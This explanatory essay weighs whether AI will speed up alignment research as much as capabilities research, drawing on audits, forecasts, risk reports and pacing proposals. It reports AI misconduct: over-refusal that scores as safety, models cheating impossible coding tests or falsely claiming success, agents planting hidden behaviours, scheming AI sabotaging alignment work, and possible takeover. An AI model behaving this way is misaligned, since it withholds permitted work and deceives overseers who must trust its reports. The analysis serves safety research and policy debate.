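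The wrong solution can also score highest. A model can easily appear safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the best acceptable solution scored 21.6, while another scored 48.0 but refused too much. The researchers had expected this and added a check for excessive refusals, without which they would have picked the less useful model.

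Even a good set of benchmarks can stop being informative. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the rankings. On deception, where lower audit scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked one 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Four methods per failure are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that moving from the middle of the rankings to the top may add little real safety.

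In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running alignment experiments from working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Designing measures is often the hardest part of experimental work, but he groups it with theory because it is similarly hard to automate. AI systems that can automate capabilities research should also be able to run alignment experiments, so he sees little need to speed up the automation of those experiments. He thinks better measures become more valuable as experiments get cheaper, because more agents will be available to use them.

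### Can AI design the measures as well?

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI agent designs benchmarks with different amounts of human help. The benchmarks were supposed to be hard for AI research agents, so a lower score meant a better benchmark. The agent had ten rounds to improve each one. AI judges checked every version, because the agent could otherwise lower scores by making the benchmark impossible.

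The task in one of the benchmarks is to judge whether researchers have answered a reviewer's criticism of their scientific paper. The table compares this benchmark with one that the agent designed alone, on a topic it chose.

| Human help | Score of the model that built it | Score of Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 98 |
| One sentence on what to measure | 84 | 83 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 44 | 66 |

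Without help, the agent produced a benchmark that current models could almost solve. Detailed instructions helped far more than a one-sentence goal. The AI judges caught some basic mistakes, including a benchmark that revealed its answers and a source that the agent had cited but never retrieved.

The comparison is rough. The "no help" result comes from a single run on a different topic, and on another benchmark, detailed instructions lowered Claude Opus 5's score only from 91 to 84. The tests also measured research ability, not alignment, where the right answer can be harder to determine. Li and colleagues expect agents to need less help as models improve.

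Agents have occasionally designed better tests of their work without being asked. In one run, they were asked to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that later training would not remove it. They reached the top score almost immediately, then built harder tests and used them to find better methods. They did much the same when the researchers repeated the run. The goal was clear in this case and the only problem was that the test was too easy, so agents may find it harder to notice when a test measures the wrong thing.

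Some research tasks, such as judging which questions are worth pursuing, may never get a reliable score. *Alignment is not solved* says these tasks could become the bottleneck, but suggests that models could try many things, filter the results and replicate the most interesting ones until people trust them.

### Is there a measure of alignment progress overall?

Estimating how much AI speeds up alignment research requires a measure of overall progress, like Anthropic's index for capabilities. Automated audits are the closest thing alignment has to one. In an article from AEI, an American think tank, Anthropic's head of alignment research, Jan Leike, calls them an imperfect metric, but the first in alignment that researchers can try to improve step by step. Petri's audit scores showed misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's models falling substantially over 2025, and Google and OpenAI also made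 progress.

That trend is encouraging, but it combines better alignment with anything else that changes how models behave in tests, including their growing ability to recognise when they are being tested. It also doesn't show how fast alignment would have improved without AI's help.

A falling failure rate may not mean less danger. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests multiplying the rate of misaligned behaviour by the harm each instance could do, which may grow as models become more capable. If the rate halves in a year while the possible harm triples, the expected harm rises by half, so by this measure alignment has worsened even though every benchmark has improved.

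*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes to measure how much work it takes to make a model meet a stated safety target with a given method, and how this "alignment burden" changes as models become more capable. If the burden grows more slowly than capability, alignment gets easier with scale, and if it grows faster, unfinished work builds up. Each result would apply to one risk, one method and one way of testing, so a better method could change it. The framework also distinguishes between alignment as measured by ordinary tests, alignment as measured by a closer audit, and a model's true alignment, which nobody observes directly.

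Developers eventually need to judge a whole model, including failures that no benchmark measures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a research programme whose final product is a probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning secretly working towards its own goals. Agents can raise the score on ten known failures without establishing that probability.

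## Will alignment research speed up less than capabilities research?

A capabilities researcher can test a new training method by training a model with it and looking at the test scores. An alignment researcher can do the same only for failures that somebody has learned to measure. If AI helps most where results are easy to score, capabilities research will speed up more. However, capabilities research also depends more on computer chips, so a shortage could slow it while alignment research continues.

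Nobody has measured the two speed-ups side by side. The evidence is a numerical forecast, several arguments about how the two kinds of work differ, and an outside review of why one company's models are safe for now.

### A forecast for ten research areas

One forecaster spent about a week forecasting the order in which ten areas of AI research would become ten times as fast with AI's help, but gave no dates. Five of the areas belong to AI safety: interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge), AI control (ways to use a model safely even if it has bad goals), and tests for dangerous capabilities. The other five make AI more capable or cheaper: pre-training (a model's initial training), later training, the production of training data, the software that lets a model act as an agent, and efficiency.

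Each area has a score from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores where AI should be able to speed up the work more easily. The forecaster averaged each area's scores, weighting the factors by importance. The table's last column shows how much each factor adds to the lead of capabilities research. It is the difference between the two areas' scores, multiplied by the factor's weight and divided by 8.6, the sum of the weights.

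| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Added to capabilities' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | 0.01 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | 0.38 |
| Plenty of data to train on | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | 0.08 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | 1.18 |
| Little need for computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | 0.34 |
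| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | 0.30 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 | 1.24 |

Feedback and computing power have the largest weights, and their effects almost cancel out. Clearer feedback adds 1.18 points to the lead of capabilities research, but capabilities research also needs more computing power, which subtracts 1.05. Most of the remaining lead exists because alignment depends more on insight, because companies gain more from automating capabilities research, and because an AI system with bad goals would have more reason to sabotage alignment work.

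Capabilities research loses its lead if computing limits matter about twice as much as the forecaster assumed. Before division by 8.6, the other six factors give capabilities research a lead of 19.7, and each unit of weight on computing power reduces that lead by 3.62. The averages are therefore equal when that weight is about 5.4 (19.7/3.62) instead of 2.5. Giving all seven factors the same weight would instead widen the lead to 2.7 points.

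Better feedback would help alignment almost as much. If alignment researchers had feedback as clear as capabilities researchers have, and nothing else changed, the lead would fall to 0.06 points.

The two groups' scores also overlap. Software for agents scores highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory lowest, at 4.04. But pre-training scores only 5.37, below three of the five safety areas, because it needs so much computing power.

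The scores are rough. The forecaster skimmed papers and read AI-written reports about daily work in each area, counted papers on Google Scholar to judge how much data existed, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate ten papers per area for creativity. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also scored every area. The forecaster's own judgement made up five-eighths of the final average, and the chatbots' scores made up the rest. The forecaster asks readers to take the conclusions lightly and notes that the model leaves out how well researchers can divide up the work and how often they have to wait for other people. The scores measure how well an area suits automation, so 6.45 against 5.21 does not mean that capabilities research will speed up 24% more.

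One critic of the forecast expects capabilities researchers' feedback to get worse. When models can do most tasks that take a week, testing whether a new model is better may also take a long time, unless researchers speed up the tests or find a quicker substitute. Pre-training already has a substitute, which is how well a model predicts text, but most other areas don't. If the feedback score for capabilities research fell from 7.5 to 5.5, its lead over alignment research would shrink from 1.24 points to 0.66.

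Alignment researchers have always needed substitute measures, because nobody can try the natural test of whether a powerful AI system is trustworthy, which would be to give it enough power to take over and see what it does. The critic thinks many of these substitutes can use short tasks, so AI could help with them sooner. But somebody has to judge whether a substitute measures alignment.

### Errors that survive checking

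The most detailed argument that alignment will lag is about this kind of judgement. Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute make it in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps researchers to align the next generation and estimate the probability that it is not scheming. They think this plan could produce a convincing safety assessment for a dangerous model even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work.

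Bowkis and colleagues start with fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to define a bus precisely. But people's judgement is systematically flawed on other fuzzy tasks, and Bowkis and colleagues think a safety assessment depends on at least two of these. One is deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a more capable model in real use. Another is combining many uncertain results into one probability.

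Whole fields have shared such errors before. Astronomers were wrong about the Sun, and nineteenth-century physicists believed that an invisible medium called the aether carried light. Physics could recover because researchers kept testing their ideas, and the wrong theory did little harm in the meantime. But a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

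Human alignment researchers make such errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors would be harder to find in work by AI agents:

- Developers train agents partly on human approval. This removes the kinds of error that reviewers notice and leaves the kinds they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not expect. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would give the test away to the model taking it.
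- Agents that share a model, training data and training methods are likely to be wrong in the same way at the same time.
- Agents produce much more research than people do. Reviewers then have less time for each result, and more hidden connections between results to find.
- A method for aligning superintelligent AI may depend on arguments that no person can follow.

A shared mistake can make a large body of research worth much less than it seems. Suppose a developer initially thinks a new model is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten papers each report that the model passed a different test. A safe model would always pass each test, and a scheming one would pass half the time. If the tests are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten tests rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case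 any model would pass all ten. The probability of scheming then falls only to about 9%. Another thousand papers relying on the same theory would leave it at about 9%, so AI agents that could write them all in a week would add almost no evidence that the model is safe.

Agents may eventually design the measures of alignment as well as the methods. Bowkis and colleagues expect that reviewers would find flaws in those measures harder to spot than flaws in measures designed by humans. Any method that agents later developed using a flawed measure would inherit the flaw.

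They cite some evidence that models already misreport their work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both. The evaluators could recognise these failures because they knew the tasks had no solution, whereas in open-ended research nobody knows the answer in advance.

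Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, both with unsolved problems. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over. For instance, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent may just learn to predict the results of bad tests. Developers could also use scalable oversight to break a hard judgement into easier ones, as when two AI systems debate a claim and a person judges a single disputed point. So far, these methods have no good way to combine many uncertain judgements that may all be wrong for the same reason.

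The argument shows how a failure could happen but not how often it would, and it is still relevant to how much AI can speed up alignment research. Checking the agents' work carefully takes up some of the time AI saved, but if developers accept it quickly, alignment may appear to advance faster than it does. Capabilities researchers have less of this trouble because a bad idea usually leads to a bad test score.

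### Tests that are too dangerous to run

Researchers in most fields can eventually test an idea by trying it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by a researcher on the AI Security Institute's alignment team, compares how safely alignment and capabilities researchers can do this. The most direct test usually carries the most risk. For example, giving patients a new drug shows whether it works but may kill them, and the safe test in a dish may give the wrong answer.

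A company that wants AI to do profitable work can move gradually towards direct tests. Mistakes may cost it money or get it into legal trouble, but it can survive several and learn from them. Capabilities researchers can also turn vague questions into measurable ones. They may not know in advance which research ideas are good, but if they try enough of them, the good ones improve benchmark scores. Researchers can get this feedback safely, although the research can still be dangerous because the resulting model may be misaligned.

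The most direct test of an alignment method for superintelligent AI would be to build the system, release it and see whether a catastrophe follows, but researchers could not use the result to improve the method. A much safer test is to ask experts whether a piece of alignment research looks good, but this rewards the convincing errors that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

Alignment researchers have some tests between these extremes. For example, Anthropic's automated researchers reduced ten kinds of measurable bad behaviour, though Chen and colleagues caution that this may not carry over to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. In its note, the alignment team treats the existence of such tests as the main point in dispute. If researchers can find tasks whose feedback is both fairly safe and fairly direct, AI has something to improve at. If they can't, automated alignment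 could fail even though the problem has a solution.

Another objection in the note is that alignment and capabilities research have no common unit of progress, which makes it doubtful that their speeds can be compared. Researchers need to solve alignment for each level of capability before AI reaches that level. Depending on how much alignment work remains, they could succeed even if alignment research speeds up less than capabilities research, or fail even if it speeds up more.

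### Will companies be ready to automate alignment?

A more capable model is of little use to alignment research if nobody has prepared for it. According to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, one version of the case for automated alignment assumes that AI's capabilities limit the research. On that assumption, the research would become more productive just as AI became more dangerous. Some forecasters have inferred that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

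The position paper calls this assumption a mistake, arguing that the main barriers are structural and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. This greatly affects the estimate. If an organisation needs a year to hire reviewers and agree on procedures, and the critical period lasts six months, it has to start well before it has the model it is waiting for. The same barriers could slow capabilities research, but companies have stronger commercial reasons to remove them there.

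In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith lists some practical obstacles. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of good research for AI to learn from and few experts to give it feedback. Somebody also has to do the tedious work of setting up the systems. Even if a company had an AI system as good as the best human alignment researchers, it might not give the system enough time or computing power to finish the job.

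Companies may also prefer to use their best AI for capabilities research. One critic points out that most of the people they already employ work on capabilities. Unless that changes, most human-level AI systems will too. A company with a lead of a few months could always argue that it cannot spare these systems for alignment research. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

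Alignment could get a small share of the work without falling further behind, though. If a company always devotes 5% of its research labour to alignment, and AI multiplies that labour by ten, alignment and capabilities both get ten times as much. Whether alignment keeps up then depends on how much each field gains from the extra labour.

### A shortage of chips may slow capabilities more

Defenders of automated alignment think alignment research could gain more from AI assistance than capabilities research. Capabilities researchers often need large training runs to find out whether an idea works, so AI agents may produce ideas faster than the available chips can test them. Some alignment research needs much less computing power. In the forecast, alignment theory scores 10 out of 10 on this factor and pre-training scores 2.12.

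Suppose thinking makes up half of the input to capabilities research and 80% of the input to alignment research, with computing power making up the rest. AI increases thinking a hundredfold, while the computing power for experiments stays the same. If enough thinking can make up for missing experiments, as in Cotra's square-root formula, capabilities research goes 10 times as fast and alignment research about 40 times. If thinking and computing power are as hard to substitute for each other as inputs are in the median research field, capabilities research can go at most 2 times as fast and alignment research at most 5 times, however much thinking AI adds.

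Alignment gains more in both cases, but only because it is assumed in the example to need fewer experiments. A commenter on *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* points out that this assumption conflicts with Anthropic's plans, since the company has argued that it has to build the most advanced AI systems to do safety research on them. If that is right, alignment experiments will need more and more computing power too. The advantage disappears if thinking makes up only half of the input to alignment research as well.

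AI researchers do not directly speed up the gains in capabilities that come from more chips. Cotra calculates that if chips and algorithms used to contribute equally to capabilities progress, AI could triple the pace of both alignment and capabilities research while capabilities advanced only twice as fast as before. Alignment would then gain on capabilities until companies bought chips faster as well. Growth in chips would also keep capabilities advancing at about half the old pace even if all research on algorithms stopped.

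### How much of alignment is ordinary science?

The case that alignment research will keep up also depends on whether people can check the work. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a score improved. In "normal science", a term he uses more broadly than Kuhn did, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or a piece of mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can do little except think about it.

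Much of capabilities research tries to raise a measurable score, which should be the easiest kind of research for AI to learn. But Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research resembles biology or physics, where people have a decent record of telling good work from bad. He is therefore fairly optimistic about automating it, though he expects this to be harder than automating research that improves a score.

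Commercial pressure may help alignment research, because companies want AI to do biology, engineering and many other kinds of work that are hard to check, which gives them good reason to pay for better ways of checking it. Difficulty checking results could also slow the parts of capabilities research that a single score can't measure.

Carlsmith expects a speed-up in empirical alignment research, the easier part, to help speed up conceptual research, the harder part. Once AI can run alignment experiments reliably, it could run huge numbers of them to improve the tools for judging harder work. It could test oversight methods, study when good behaviour in training carries over to new situations, and look for signs of scheming.

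He sees limits to this optimism. Companies may automate capabilities research before they automate science in general, in which case solutions from other fields would arrive too late. Mistakes in those fields may also do less harm than mistakes in alignment research. And a scheming AI system might do honest work in biology while sabotaging or withholding its best alignment research, so its record in other fields would be a misleading guide to its alignment work.

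Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that AI can do useful alignment experiments. They differ more on the later step of deciding what all the results imply about the next model. Carlsmith hopes that better oversight will make this judgement more reliable. Bowkis and colleagues think current oversight methods fail at this step because the results are not independent. More experiments would settle the matter only if they also showed which assumptions the earlier ones shared.

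Some researchers want to train AI to reason better about questions without a known answer, because they think alignment needs this skill more than capabilities research does. A critic replies that capabilities research needs it too. For example, asking a model to think step by step was at first a simple way to get better answers, but it later inspired the methods that produced reasoning models. Supporters answer that companies already work so hard on automating AI research that outsiders would add little, and that training a model in philosophy probably does little for its engineering. One supporter has heard from capabilities researchers that training on a single subject usually does not carry over very far to other subjects, at least on a small scale. Both sides rely mostly on examples.

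### Shifting effort towards safety

Even if AI suits capabilities research better, companies could make up for this by giving alignment a larger share of their AI labour. Suppose a company raises that share from 5% to 25%. Alignment research gets five times as much labour, while capabilities research loses only about a fifth of its labour. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's allowance for duplicated work, alignment research would go 3.3 times as fast and capabilities research would slow to 84% of its former pace.

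That would change the ratio between alignment and capabilities research by a factor of about four, enough to offset a large difference in how well AI can automate the two. But it works only if alignment research can use the extra labour, and a company that slows its capabilities research may worry about falling behind competitors. Outsiders also cannot easily check how companies divide their resources now, as METR found at Anthropic.

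Giving alignment researchers early access to new models is a smaller step. The ten-area forecast suggests that companies could use each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. Suppose a company replaces its best model every six months, and each new model makes researchers twice as productive as the last. Over those six months, alignment researchers would do the equivalent of 12 months of work at the previous pace, and capabilities researchers would do 11, so the head start would let alignment researchers do about 9% more.

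Alignment researchers can also prepare before better models arrive. The forecaster recommends writing detailed research proposals, publishing failed experiments for AI to learn from, and building models with known faults for agents to practise on. Better software for automating alignment experiments may also help capabilities researchers, who run many similar experiments. The forecaster accepts that risk because they expect alignment to benefit more.

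### Why is the risk from today's models low?

A direct measure of relative progress would compare how much harm a model could do with how well developers can align it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to making this comparison. It argues that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models is low because the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. A further reason is that Anthropic expects its safeguards to prevent most of the harm that less widespread misalignment could cause.

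METR's best guess in October, given in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was indeed low. METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to alignment training or safeguards. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

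A model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its goals are, so low risk does not show that alignment has kept up with capabilities. As models become more capable, safety depends more on alignment and safeguards. The risk seems to have risen already. Anthropic rated it "very low" in its first risk report and "low" in its second, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that a model's abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

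This is some evidence that alignment is behind, but it doesn't measure how fast either field is moving. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review covers only one company at one time. A rating can also rise because the raters have become more careful.

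### Observations that could settle the question

Some of the evidence that would separate the two cases is already within reach.

| Observation | If alignment lags | If alignment keeps up or gains |
|---|---|---|
| How well agents repeat finished research projects | Well in capabilities, but badly where alignment needs judgement | About equally well in both |
| Timed trials of researchers with and without AI | More time saved in capabilities | At least as much time saved in alignment |
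| What researchers wait for | Alignment researchers wait for people to judge results | Capabilities researchers wait for chips |
| Predictions of a new model's failures, made before testing it | No better with each new model | More accurate with each new model |
| Why outside reviewers rate the risk as low | The models are not capable enough to do great harm | The models are well aligned and the safeguards work |

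Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI agents on finished research projects. Evaluators would choose projects that ended after a model's training data was collected, give an agent the notes and code from partway through, and compare its next steps with what the researchers did. Because they know how the project turned out, evaluators can score decisions that would otherwise be hard to judge. But few alignment projects have an outcome that everyone accepts as correct.

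Bowkis and colleagues also suggest asking agents to forecast groups of related events. An agent that treats related events as independent will be too confident about how many of them will happen. These forecasts would test the same skill as combining evidence from ten papers that share an assumption, but evaluators could check the answers.

Timed trials would need to include researchers from both fields and give them the same AI tools. Asking researchers how much time they saved would not be enough, as METR's 2025 trial showed. The trials would also have to count the time spent checking results. Otherwise, alignment research could appear to speed up because researchers accepted more work that nobody had checked properly.

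A developer's alignment researchers could test the judgement that matters most by writing down, before the developer tests a new model, which failures they expect and how often. If AI is improving their understanding of alignment, these predictions should become more accurate even as models become more capable. But the predictions would cover only failures that researchers can safely observe, so a good record would be weaker evidence about models far more capable than any they had tested.

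## What changes if both speed up equally?

AI might speed up alignment and capabilities research by the same factor. In a dialogue written by a commenter on *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, Bob worries that there will be no time to solve alignment once AI makes capabilities research very fast. Alice replies that AI will speed up alignment research too, so the situation may not be very different. Alice is right that the same field would finish first, but the calendar time between the two finishing dates would be much shorter.

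### A two-line model

This model assumes, for illustration, that at today's pace alignment needs 25 more years and dangerous AI systems are 10 years away. It also assumes that AI makes research in both fields *s* times as fast, except for *a* years of alignment work and *c* years of capabilities work, which continue at today's pace.

years until alignment is ready = (25 − *a*)/*s* + *a*

years until AI is dangerous = (10 − *c*)/*s* + *c*

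| Case | Alignment ready | AI dangerous | Alignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 25 years | 10 years | 15 years late |
| Everything 5 times as fast | 5 years | 2 years | 3 years late |
| 5 years of alignment's work stay slow | 9 years | 2 years | 7 years late |
| 5 years of capabilities' work stay slow | 5 years | 6 years | 1 year early |
| 5 years of each stay slow | 9 years | 6 years | 3 years late |

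If AI development and alignment research both go five times as fast, dangerous AI still arrives first and alignment still takes 2.5 times as long. But the gap shrinks from 15 years to three, so a much shorter delay in AI would close it. Companies and governments might agree to delay AI by three years even if they would never agree to 15.

A three-year delay is enough only if alignment researchers can keep using AI during it. When dangerous AI arrives in year two, they have done 10 of the 25 years of work they need. The remaining 15 years of work take three calendar years at the faster pace, but would take 15 if the delay also stopped them from using AI.

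The larger the speed-up, the more the result depends on the slow work, because alignment's shortfall approaches *a* − *c* as *s* grows. With a large enough speed-up, the field with more slow work finishes last. At a factor of five, alignment finishes first only if capabilities research has at least 3.75 more years of slow work than alignment.

Slow work matters less at today's speed-up. If both fields went 1.8 times as fast, which is the estimated speed-up for capabilities research at Anthropic, alignment would take almost 14 years, and five years of slow work would hold back dangerous AI only until year eight. But larger speed-ups may come soon. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, expects AI systems that can replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines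 Update*).

### What could hold capabilities back?

Some of the work behind more capable AI happens outside research. Companies have to make chips, build data centres and connect them to enough power, and better algorithms do not directly speed up that work. The forecast in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) therefore assumes that computing power grows by about 180% a year, however fast research goes. The forecaster considers this reasonable for about two years.

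The same forecast includes a slow step within capabilities research. Researchers must judge whether a better test score means a more useful model, and they may have to try the model in the real world to find out. The forecaster assumes that AI gets better at this judgement only a sixth as fast as it gets better at predicting which small experiments will work at full scale. Under that assumption, the forecast date for AI that can outdo top experts at almost everything is February 2029. If both skills improve at the faster rate, the date is June 2027.

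One slow skill thus adds 20 months to a forecast of about seven months. The sixth is an assumption. Alignment research probably depends on this kind of judgement even more, so this bottleneck may not help it catch up.

### What keeps its old pace?

If both kinds of research in the model speed up by a factor of five, each makes five years of progress per calendar year. Dangerous AI then arrives in two years instead of ten, so activities that keep their old pace lose most of the time they had.

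Legislation is the clearest example. A US Congress lasts two years, so shortening ten years to two would leave lawmakers one Congress instead of five in which to pass a law and correct its mistakes. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the problem to the hobbits trying to rouse Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled. Democrats, whose leaders have called for a bill, take control of Congress in January, but the White House may resist.

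Legislatures can pass laws quickly when they feel they must. In March 2020, Congress passed a pandemic relief package of about $2 trillion within two weeks of the declaration of a national emergency. But that law mostly distributed money. Enforcing a law on AI requires people who can tell whether a developer is complying, and governments have to find and train them.

Institutions also need time to learn from what they try, and Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks AI already moves too fast for them. A single company can act more quickly. Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and by the end of November it had begun working with some evaluators. Nobody yet knows how well this arrangement will work, and a regulator would need some experience with it to write sensible rules requiring it everywhere.

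Experience with deployed systems accumulates only as fast as people use them. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes compulsory testing periods and notes that more capable models have problems that are hard to bring out in short tests, such as faults that appear when many agents work together, a task is very long, or a model has a memory. Running a thousand copies of a model at once does not show testers what one copy does after a month. The proposal would therefore count the wait in calendar days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90.

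People also need time to understand results. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* discusses a company that stops advancing its AI and uses its existing models for alignment research instead. In one model of this plan, the company gets 10 to 1,000 times as many hours of research. But if the methods rely on human supervision, the number of supervisors and how fast they think could cut the gain drastically. In the two-line model, *a* includes the supervisors' reading time. It also includes the time researchers take to agree with one another, if developers have to wait for that agreement.

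A deliberate delay helps all these activities, because it gives them calendar time directly. Faster alignment research does not.

### Anthropic's two delays

Dario Amodei announced two delays at Anthropic on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the main purpose is to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft, and no incident prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to safety work.

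The other delay is that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend that period substantially.

The AI Futures Project expects the six-week postponement to matter much less than the 14-day wait. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the project's model, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's capabilities researchers continue to work during the six weeks, so much of what they learn will go into the new AI model when training starts. The 14-day wait would slow the research itself each time there is a new model.

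Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how waiting periods would change when superintelligence arrives. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give estimates for their proposal that companies spend no more than 15% of their computing power on capabilities research from January 2027 and use the rest for purposes such as serving customers and safety research.

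| Measure | What it delays | By how long | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
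| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 15% limit on computing power | The period of very rapid, AI-driven progress | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or use its model, so they don't independently support one another. The figures for waiting periods also assume that developers will keep waiting throughout the coming rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

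A wait delays research by less than its own length because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose each new model makes them twice as productive as the last. During a 14-day wait, they do half as much as they would with the new model, so they lose seven days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that even if all progress stopped during each wait, the waits would add only 84 days over six generations of models. If researchers kept using the older model, the total would be 42 days, close to Gould and Bostock's 37.

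This kind of wait also gives alignment researchers a head start with each new model, whereas postponing a training run delays their access to better AI help too.

The two-line model gives a shortfall of three years. A three-day delay covers 0.3% of it, a 126-day delay covers about 12%, and a one-year delay covers a third. At today's pace, a one-year delay would have covered only a fifteenth of the shortfall.

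### The case for longer delays

Amodei has argued for more time than his measures would provide. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) said that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what goes wrong, so a year of delay should now produce more knowledge.

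Lifland does not think a year or two would be enough, even with AI doing much of the research. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a long slowdown with China. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. He wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape (Mowshowitz, *Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026).

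These positions differ mainly over how much work alignment still needs. In the model, if alignment needed 12 more years at today's pace instead of 25, a fivefold speed-up would leave it less than five months late, and a 60-day waiting period would cover most of that. If alignment needed 60 years, it would be ten years late.

### The case against them

Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. In his September essay, he says AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. If so, a three-year delay would lead to a great many deaths, and supporters of a delay have to weigh those against the deaths a catastrophe would cause.

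Competition is the most common objection. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are usually no more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and take greater risks. (An AI company sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect the views in it.) A three-year delay by one company, or even one country, would be several times longer than its lead.

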